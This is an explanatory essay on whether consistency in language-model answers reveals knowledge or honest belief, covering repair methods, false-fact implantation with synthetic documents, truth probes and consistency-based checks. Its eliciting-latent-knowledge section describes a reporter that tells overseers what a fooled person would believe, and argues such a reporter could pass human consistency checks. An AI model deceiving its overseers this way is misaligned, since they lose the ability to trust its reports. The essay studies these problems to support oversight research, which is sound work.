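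The test questions were mostly new but of the same kinds as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty helps with kinds of implication the model never trained on. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also took LXMERT's original answers and reversed the second answer in each conflicting pair. Consistency rose to 87.6%, far above what training achieved, but accuracy fell to 65.8%, since the reversed answer may well have been the correct one. The network itself hadn't changed, so a rise in consistency alone isn't evidence of anything about the network.

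### Giving equivalent problems the same diagram

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 1,500 logic problems whose rules all had the form "if A, then B". They then tested it on new problems and on rewritten versions of them that never occurred in training. For example, "if A, then B" might become the logically equivalent "either not A, or B". They measured how often the model's verdict changed between the two versions.

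The LoGIST repair gives the language model a second source of information. Software converts the premises into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that branches on whether each basic fact is true and ends in a verdict. Logically equivalent premises produce the same diagram. A small network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model uses as it reasons.

Averaged over four kinds of rewriting, the share of changed verdicts fell from 31% to 15% under one form of reinforcement learning and from 36% to 20% under another. Training on worked solutions lowered it only from 20% to 16%. Accuracy on the rewritten problems mostly rose by two to five percentage points, so the gain in consistency did not come only from repeating the same mistakes.

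This repair carried over to untrained forms much better than the 2019 retraining did, but a good part of that generalization comes from the diagram. The software identifies the two versions as equivalent before the language model reads either. The model then receives the same extra input both times, which would make its answers agree more often even if it had learned nothing about equivalence. The experiment supports the idea that the two versions had lacked a common representation inside the model, and that adding one helps. A sceptic could accept this and add that the model had no representation of the logic to connect.

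The form of the added information also mattered. When Liu and colleagues wrote out the same diagram as text in the prompt, the share of changed verdicts on problems with mixed rewritings rose slightly, from 19.0% to 21.3%. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt had little effect on the accuracy of two larger models, which went from 67.7% to 70.4% in one and from 66.9% to 66.1% in the other. If the models had already represented the equivalence and only failed to report it, these hints should probably have helped more.

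### Letting a solver overrule the model

Kassner and colleagues corrected a language model's answers without changing its network. They asked the model, Macaw, about 12,500 yes/no questions on 85 animals and plants, and stored its answers in a memory called BeliefBank. They also collected 2,612 general rules, mostly from a database of common knowledge. For example, a dog should have a tail, and nothing is both a bird and a fish.

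A program called a constraint solver then looks for the set of answers that costs least. Reversing one of the model's answers costs more if the model was confident in it, and breaking a rule costs the weight of that rule. In a real case, Macaw accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.6 for "vertebrate", and that breaking either of two rules costs 1 (trees are plants, and no plant is a vertebrate):

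| Final answers about the pine | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep all three | 1.0 |
| Reverse "vertebrate" | 0.6 |
| Reverse "plant" | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |
| Reverse "plant" and "tree" | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

The solver reverses "vertebrate", the answer that fits worst with the others. The same method can also reverse a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked such facts to being a cat, and together they outweighed the correct answer.

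The other mechanism reminds the model of its earlier answers by adding them to the prompt. Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when the prompt first stated Macaw's earlier answer that swallows are not fish. The table gives the results after all the questions, in percent. F1 measures accuracy, and it rises when a model accepts true statements and falls when it accepts false ones.

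| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminders chosen at random from answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders most relevant to the question | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver is designed to reduce broken rules, so the rise in accuracy is more informative than the high consistency. The solver had only the rules and Macaw's answers to work from, so the right answers must have had higher confidence, or fitted together better, than the wrong ones. Together, Macaw's answers contained more information about a pine than any single answer did.

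That result fits the view that the model has several partial pictures, which the solver connects. It also fits the view that the model reports its picture badly, because nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements it accepted, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Requiring more confidence before accepting a "yes" might have removed many of these errors without any rules. Kassner and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so nobody knows how much of the gain depended on connecting the answers.

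*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that doesn't need a list of rules. It uses a second language model to estimate which answers imply or contradict each other, then runs a solver. If the main model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow doesn't have feet, the system can reverse the last answer. On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a similar-sized Macaw from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Using the hand-collected rules instead raised F1 to only 86.2%. However, the second model has also learned what birds are like, so these gains are even weaker evidence of what Macaw itself had learned. The starting scores may be more revealing. Macaw started at 83.1% here but at 69.3% in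 the earlier experiment on nearly the same facts, perhaps because the questions had a different format.

A narrower repair uses only the rule that a claim and its negation should get opposite answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies this rule when a model chooses its answers, and reports that doing so improved both models tested, without any training.

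### Whether a reminder reveals knowledge or supplies it

The swallow example looks like strong evidence that Macaw had the knowledge all along. The prompt reminded Macaw that swallows are not fish, a statement Macaw itself had produced. To conclude that swallows have no gills, Macaw also needed some link between gills and fish, which the prompt did not supply. On this reading, Macaw had both pieces of knowledge but did not combine them until the prompt reminded it of one, much as people repair a conflict between their beliefs once both come to mind.

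The content of the reminders must matter to some extent. The word "not" in them could also have improved Macaw's score by making the model more likely to answer "no", since most of its errors were false "yes" answers. But when Kassner and colleagues used reminders about other animals and plants, which presumably also contained many negatives, the results hardly differed from using none. Random reminders about the right animal improved accuracy but not consistency, while relevant ones improved both, as one would expect if the model were using their content.

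False reminders can also change the model's answers. Macaw correctly accepted that a poodle is a dog, but changed its answer after a reminder of its own earlier mistake that a poodle is not a mammal. So the model itself connected dogs with mammals, but it relied on the prompt for the premise, whether true or false. Part of the benefit also seems to have come from the reminders being accurate. F1 was 74.5% when the researchers drew the reminders from Macaw's original answers to all the questions. It was higher when they built up the memory gradually, so that later reminders could draw on answers that earlier ones had improved. Kassner and colleagues say they can only speculate about why reminders help. They suggest that a reminder focuses attention on an important fact or clears up an ambiguity, such as whether "swallow" refers to the bird.

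A model can also follow a statement in its prompt without taking it to be true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model and used a tool that translates the model's activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly in the translations than when the prompt contained no false fact. When the model did go along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. An answer that agrees with a reminder may therefore reflect the reminder rather than the model's own view.

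Written reasoning gives clearer evidence, because the model writes its own reminders. Gu and Chen found that turning reasoning on raised the share of question families in which GPT-5.4-mini answered every question correctly from 60.3% to 85.4%. The model had no outside help, so it must have been able to produce whatever the right answers required. But it may have worked the answers out afresh instead of retrieving them from a record that its direct answers failed to reflect. Reasoning also does not always remove the inconsistency. On Jiang and Zhai's longest lists, with 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high was right 94% of the time on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one.

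### Changing one answer and watching the others

If a model's answers about vipers depend on one record, changing that record should change all of them. Hase and colleagues tested this with the small true-or-false models whose beliefs they had measured. When a model wrongly judged a fact false, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, they adjusted its weights until it judged the fact true. Then they checked how it judged an implied claim, such as that a viper has a brain.

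After an edit, the models judged the implied claim correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the editing method. With the best method, the figure rose from 58.3% before the edit to 75.5% after it, so the edit corrected, on balance, only about two in five of the wrong judgments. When the researchers made ten edits in a row before checking, the figure fell to between 49% and 61%.

A general shift toward "true" could not easily explain the improvement, since the same edits changed only about 5% of the answers to other questions. But the claims may have changed because they were about the same animal, rather than because they followed from the edited fact. In another dataset, with open questions about people, Hase and colleagues found that changing one answer about a person altered 52% to 59% of the answers to logically unrelated questions about that person, compared with 36% to 46% of answers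 in general. Since an edit can affect unrelated answers about the same subject, some of the apparent inference about vipers may be spillover.

Hase and colleagues also reversed each of 8,642 answers in turn and recorded which others changed. On average, each edit altered more than 1,100 of them. The researchers examined samples of these links and could see no reason why one answer affected another. Some answers changed after more than half of the edits. These may have had margins close to zero, so that any disturbance reversed them. In that case, the links would be little evidence of how the model organizes what it knows. Adjusting weights is also imprecise, because a network uses the same weights for many subjects. The editing method could therefore cause the spillover even if the model's knowledge were well organized.

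More recent editing methods have a related problem. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits don't spread properly to related knowledge and that the original facts remain in the model. A mask fitted to a small number of edits also brought back the original answers for other edited facts, which shows that the edits hid the old answers without replacing what produced them.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

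In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how widely a false fact affects a model's answers when the model learns it in different ways. One of their 24 facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They put the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the network directly, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, from a world in which the fact was true. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

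The tests covered consequences of the implanted fact as well as the fact itself. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens. Merely memorizing a sentence about cakes would not change a model's estimate of the maintenance budget. Prompted models and those trained on documents usually drew such consequences, except for the most blatantly false facts. Direct editing mostly failed, and often implanted just one aspect of the fact.

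The two successful methods gave different results when a second model argued against the false fact. The prompted models often abandoned it, while the models trained on documents mostly defended it. This is another reason to doubt that a reminder in a prompt changes what a model holds to be true.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the fact indirectly. Repetition alone mainly taught models to repeat the fact, without teaching them much about what follows from it.

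Both the sceptical view and its rivals can cite this result as support. The descriptions behind the documents spelled out some consequences of each fact, so varied documents may have taught the model many of the implications one at a time. If so, the training was a much larger version of the 2019 retraining. But writing code for an oven is very different from reading an article, and one model that had learned a false law of gravity adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents are unlikely to have covered every such case, so the model probably connected the new fact to things it already knew.

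The gravity example also produced one of the clearest inconsistencies in these experiments. The false law was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square. The trained model used the cube when it solved physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false. The model had kept the correct law alongside the false one, and the task determined which it used, just as Lewis switched between his two maps of Princeton. The request may have helped by hinting that the text contained errors, but it didn't identify them, so the model must have had the correct law available to recognize the false one.

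### Why one repair cannot settle the question

The repairs suggest different causes in different models. The threshold correction supports a reporting fault in the small logic models, and the 2019 retraining supports surface learning in the visual ones. LoGIST, the BeliefBank solver and relevant reminders support a missing connection, though the solver may have worked partly because Macaw tends to answer "yes". The implanted facts suggest that training can build connections if a fact appears in enough settings, and that an old record can survive underneath a new one. Nobody has tried all the repairs on one model with one set of questions, so these results don't conflict.

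Even then, a repair might make the answers consistent without correcting the fault. For the model that counted one bird, a short program could read its answer to "How many birds?" and overwrite its other three answers to match. All four would then be consistent, whether the network had no record of the birds behind its yes/no answers, had one that it garbled, or had several that conflicted. The BeliefBank solver works in much the same way. Failed repairs are no easier to interpret, because the attempt may have been too weak or too clumsy to reach the cause.

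The most informative repairs move information within a model without adding any from outside. The addition experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues came close to this by copying activations from a higher layer to a lower one. The knowledge could only have come from the model, and the place where the activations had to be copied showed where the connection was missing. An equivalent test for the birds would be to copy the network's count into the process that answers "Is there 1 bird?" and see whether the answer changes to "yes".

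## Whether consistent answers are evidence of truth or honest belief

If a model counts one bird in a photograph and then answers "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", at least one of its two answers is false, and we can know this without looking at the photograph. If it answers "yes", both answers may be true or both may be false, because false answers can be as consistent with each other as true ones.

Contradictions therefore put a lower limit on the number of false answers, but finding none doesn't put an upper limit on it. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 separate pairs of questions and finds contradictions in 120. At least 120 of the 2,000 answers must be false, so the model's accuracy is at most 94%. If the tester finds no contradictions, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

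### Perfect consistency without knowledge

A model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect consistency score on a test that contains only equivalent questions. Adding negated questions would detect this model, but not one that answers each claim at random and gives the opposite answer to its negation. The second model would never contradict itself on such pairs but would be right only half the time.

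People can also be consistent about things they don't know. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Choosing post A in one comparison and post B when the same pair came up in reverse would have been a contradiction. The answers contained no contradictions, but only 60% of the answers on the test pairs were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

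### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model could also represent the truth and consistently report something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must in some way represent the screen.

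The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the information in the predictor. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give those answers. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the reporter matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

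Asking logically related questions about a single theft would not expose the human simulator. It would answer that the diamond is on the pedestal, that the pedestal is not empty and that nobody has taken the diamond. Someone fooled by the video would believe all three, and they are consistent with one another.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider checking the reporter's answers across many situations. Two thefts might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious on camera in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related check involving ten attempted thefts. The screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report the diamond missing the first nine times and safe the tenth,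 although the last two attempts hardly differ. Training could penalize such jumps. But a predictor might store information as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing the text, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

A human simulator that treats each situation separately will contradict itself across situations. The main hope behind these checks is that avoiding such contradictions takes more computation than telling the truth. If so, training that penalized both inconsistency and computation could favor honesty.

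Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. A dishonest reporter only has to pass the consistency checks that people can apply, which they call winning the "look consistent game". The effort this takes depends mostly on how people think, while the effort of honest translation grows with the complexity of the predictor, so cheating could take less effort if the predictor is complex enough. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. However, they call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open that some check might make honesty take much less effort.

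### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied a consistency check to a model's activations instead of its answers. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a network are likely to obey. In particular, a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for something in the activations that follows this rule:

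1. Write each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that converts the activations for each text into a probability p that the text is true, by minimizing the loss below, averaged over all the questions.
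5. Answer each question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and choose "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The loss for one question is:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, a probe could give every text a probability of 0.5 and have no loss. The term with the minimum penalizes this because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 have no loss.

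Training uses no correct answers, but the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", since reversing all the answers of a fully confident probe leaves the loss at zero. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would have scored at least 50%.

The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a threshold correction that made half of them positive. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method recovered only part of the available information.

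Contrast-consistent search also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method looked like a way to read the knowledge stored in a model independently of its written answers.

### Why a loss of zero does not mean truth

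Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It could be whether the answer is "yes", but it could also be whether the question contains a certain word. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The proof consists of substituting these values into the loss:

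- If h = 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0.
- If h = 0, the loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0.

For example, take a photograph of one bird and two questions about it. The table shows four features and the answers that a probe based on each would give:

| Feature h | "Is there exactly 1 bird?" | "Are there exactly 2 birds?" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer is "yes" | yes | no | 0 |
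| The question contains a "2" | no | yes | 0 |
| Always 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Always 0 | no | no | 0 |

The probe that looks for a "2" gives the same two wrong answers as the model in the original bird example. The probe that always answers "yes" also contradicts itself, because it answers "yes" both to there being exactly one bird and to there being exactly two. Its loss is still zero because the loss compares each answer only with its opposite, not with the answers to other questions. For n questions, 2ⁿ sets of answers have a loss of zero, and only one of them is entirely correct.

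A stricter loss could also penalize conflicts between questions. That would rule out answering "yes" to both, but it would still allow "no" followed by "yes", which correctly describes a photograph of two birds, and "no" to both, which describes an empty branch. Any set of answers that describes a possible scene will pass, however many logical rules the tester adds.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them or that they can be simple. In practice, what training finds depends on which features stand out most in the activations, and truth could be one of them.

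They therefore tested what the method finds by giving a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. The method had classified most of the original reviews correctly. With the added words, its average accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

A more realistic version added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, since a probe's answers are consistent and match what somebody believes. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

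In a subtler test, the examples at the start of the prompt showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies, but the prompt did not include her opinion of the final text. Almost half of the probes still predicted her wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

The original method may have worked for reasons other than its consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between the paired activations vary most. The two methods made similar predictions.

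Levinstein and Herrmann also found that a low loss does not guarantee accuracy. On simple factual sentences and their negations, their probes on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Some of the probes had simply learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

### Probes and the word "not"

Training a probe on right answers avoids some of these problems, but the probes Levinstein and Herrmann trained this way failed on negated sentences. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure was due to the models. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on negated versions of those sentences. The probes generalized to the negated sentences for none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and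 all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

If the same simple probe succeeds on one model and fails on another, the difference probably comes from the model. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which only requires doing better than guessing. So the probe wasn't necessarily accurate on all six topics, even though it carried over to all of them.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, their AUC on negated sentences was close to zero, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones.

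A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the probes did well on both kinds of sentence, which suggests that the network takes the negation into account only at that stage. This may not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed later layers of a different model.

Poulis and colleagues also found that these signals are reliable mainly when a model recalls a fact. They became unreliable when judging a sentence required an intermediate result, such as the number of cities in a list that are in Germany. A probe that detects truth well in simple sentences may therefore be of little use for the kind of question on which models most often contradict themselves.

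With suitable training data, probes can sometimes separate a model's knowledge from its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Even then, probes on the models' middle layers usually gave the right answer. However, the researchers in that experiment knew the right answers, which people would not know in the diamond case.

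### Using coherence to label data

Wen and colleagues made a broader notion of coherence work much better. Their method starts with a set of unlabeled statements, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searches for labels of "true" and "false" that maximize this score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The method measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn and calculating the probability the model assigns to it, given all the others. The weight α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions. Without a penalty for contradictions, labeling everything "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest. A simple rule, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be right, prevents this.

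For math solutions and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. On the blog posts, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with the estimated 60% for people. It did this without being given any answers, so requiring coherence can bring out accurate knowledge that a model already has.

Choosing answers for their coherence can't bring out a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the question. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because a language model associates "better poem" with many other qualities. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows theoretically that improving a model through coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces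 the data well. On this account, coherence brings a model's answers closer to the truth only if its starting assumptions already favor true answers.

A model may also sort statements more readily by something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even with a prompt about accuracy. Training on easy questions with known answers and combining several predictors sometimes helped, but no method was reliable. Instead of relying on consistency, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal response to the correct option with its responses to the wrong ones, a contrast modeled on the concealed information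 test.

### More consistent models and clinical mistakes

If consistency were a good sign of reliability, more consistent models should make fewer mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found the opposite in a medical setting. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In each test, a model produced something and then judged it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the rewritten question.

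They then used a collection of physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in realistic medical cases. For each model and medical concept, they compared how often the model reproduced those mistakes with its consistency and its score on a standard medical exam. Across 440 combinations of model and concept, higher consistency was associated with more mistakes, even among models with similar exam scores.

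The coefficient for consistency was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, where consistency is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. A rise of 0.2 in consistency multiplies the odds that a model reproduces a mistake by e^(0.2 × 1.116), or 1.25. A model that would otherwise reproduce 40% of the mistakes would then reproduce about 45%. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for correlation between results from the same model.

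The pattern held between models, but an individual model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently (p = 0.66). The finding therefore depends on differences among only ten models, and any other difference among those models could explain it.

The association may reflect a general readiness to say "yes". A model that approves whatever it is shown will usually approve its own work, which raises its consistency, and it may also accept bad medical reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Much of the association came from a single test, which checks whether a model endorses an answer it has supported with incomplete reasoning. Leaving out an important warning or follow-up step is a common medical mistake in their collection, so this test may partly measure the same fault.

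These problems make it doubtful that consistency itself causes mistakes. The result is more useful as a warning against choosing a model because it is consistent. A model that misunderstands when a symptom is urgent can make the same mistake when it gives advice and when it reviews that advice, and the review will then find nothing wrong.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Consistency checks are useful even when nobody knows the right answers. Software testers call this lack of known answers the oracle problem. One way they deal with it is metamorphic testing, which means changing a program's input in a controlled way and checking whether the output changes as it should. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied the idea to AI in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, since people are least able to grade a model's answers when the model is better at the task than they are.

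Forecasts are a natural use, because a tester can find errors long before the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a bill will pass by the end of June and a 50% probability that it will pass by the end of December. Any bill that passes by June has also passed by December, so the later date can't be less likely. A bettor could sell the model a bet that pays $100 if the bill passes by June, for $60, and buy one that pays $100 if it passes by December, for $50. That leaves $10 in hand, and the bettor keeps at least that much whatever happens:

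| When the bill passes | Bettor receives | Bettor pays | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| July to December | $100 | nothing | $110 |
| Not by December | nothing | nothing | $10 |

The size of the conflict also shows how far off the forecasts must be. If t₁ and t₂ are the correct probabilities for June and December, t₁ can't exceed t₂, so:

(0.60 − t₁) + (t₂ − 0.50) ≥ 0.10

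The two errors therefore add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is wrong by 5 points or more. The check doesn't show which one. Raising the December forecast to 70% would remove the bettor's guaranteed gain but would make that forecast worse if the bill has almost no chance of passing.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes defining understanding as a limit on such guaranteed losses and using that limit as a training goal. Andrews and Sarkar's results on stock returns give some reason for optimism, since the more coherent models in their test also tended to be more accurate. But a forecaster that gives every bill a 100% chance of passing is also safe from this kind of bettor, and it will lose money to anyone who knows how often bills fail.

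### When agreement raises the probability of truth

Agreement is good evidence when a false answer to one question would not make a matching false answer to the other more likely. For two equivalent yes/no questions with independent errors and accuracy p, the probability that both answers are right, given that they agree, is:

P(right | agree) = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.7, this is 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or 84%, so agreement makes the answer noticeably more credible. If the model instead copies its second answer from its first, agreement is guaranteed and the probability stays at 70%. The table also shows the case in which it copies half of its second answers:

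| Accuracy of each answer | Independent answers | Half copied | All copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% | 37% | 40% |

Even when a model's answers are independent, their agreement is evidence of truth only if the model is right more than half the time on that kind of yes/no question. If it is right less than half the time, agreement makes its answer less likely to be true. The 2019 counting model, for example, was right only 22.4% of the time when asked whether there was one more object than it had correctly counted.

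Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. If a model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, two independent answers will rarely be the same wrong one. The probability that an agreed answer is right is then 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09 ÷ 10), or 98%. Most of this advantage disappears if a common misconception concentrates the mistakes on one answer.

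Errors are more likely to be independent if the questions are put to the model in different ways. Rewording a question may not be enough, since GPT-4o kept making the same mistakes when Wolfram and Schein reworded or translated their prompts. A model can also easily copy its first answer if it can still see it. Using a second model may not make the errors independent either. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes.

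A better check on a count of birds would be to ask separately what is in each quarter of the photograph and add up the results. A mistake about the word "two" would not affect those answers. To check a sum, the tester could ask the model to subtract one of the numbers from the total. Generating several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer can also improve accuracy, if the lines don't all share a mistake.

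Comparing answers reached by different routes cannot expose a human simulator in the same way. Questions about the diamond, the pedestal and the thief might concern different parts of what the predictor knows, but the simulator would answer all of them with what a person watching the video would believe. Agreement among its answers is therefore evidence of what happened only to the extent that people can tell from such a video, which they can't if the thief has successfully hidden the theft.
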